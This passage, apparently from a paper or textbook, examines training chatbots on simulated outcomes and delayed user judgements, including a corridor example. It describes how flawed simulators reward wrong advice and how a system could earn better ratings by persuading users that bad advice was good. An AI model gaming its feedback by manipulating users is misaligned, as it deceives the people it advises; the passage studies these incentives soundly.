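Simulated outcomes can be wrong as well. Liang and colleagues reply that the chatbot cannot gain by distorting the simulation if the simulator never sees the conversation. This removes a reason to deceive the customer, but the simulator's own mistakes still affect training. If the simulator wrongly assumes that one brand is reliable, a chatbot that recommends that brand will get good judgements. In the corridor, if the simulator wrongly showed a door to G in the left wall of A, a person would rate going left too highly. A myopic agent would then stay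 in A, just as it does after a bad human forecast. A simulation can also stop too early, for instance after the television arrives but before it breaks. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

Instead of using the simulator, a designer could ask real users to judge the advice again after a week or a month. But if the system talks to them in the meantime, and its training counts the later judgement towards all the conversations, it can get a better judgement by persuading users that bad advice was good, as well as by giving good advice. Counting the judgement only towards the original advice would remove the incentive to persuade users in later conversations, although those conversations could still influence what users say.
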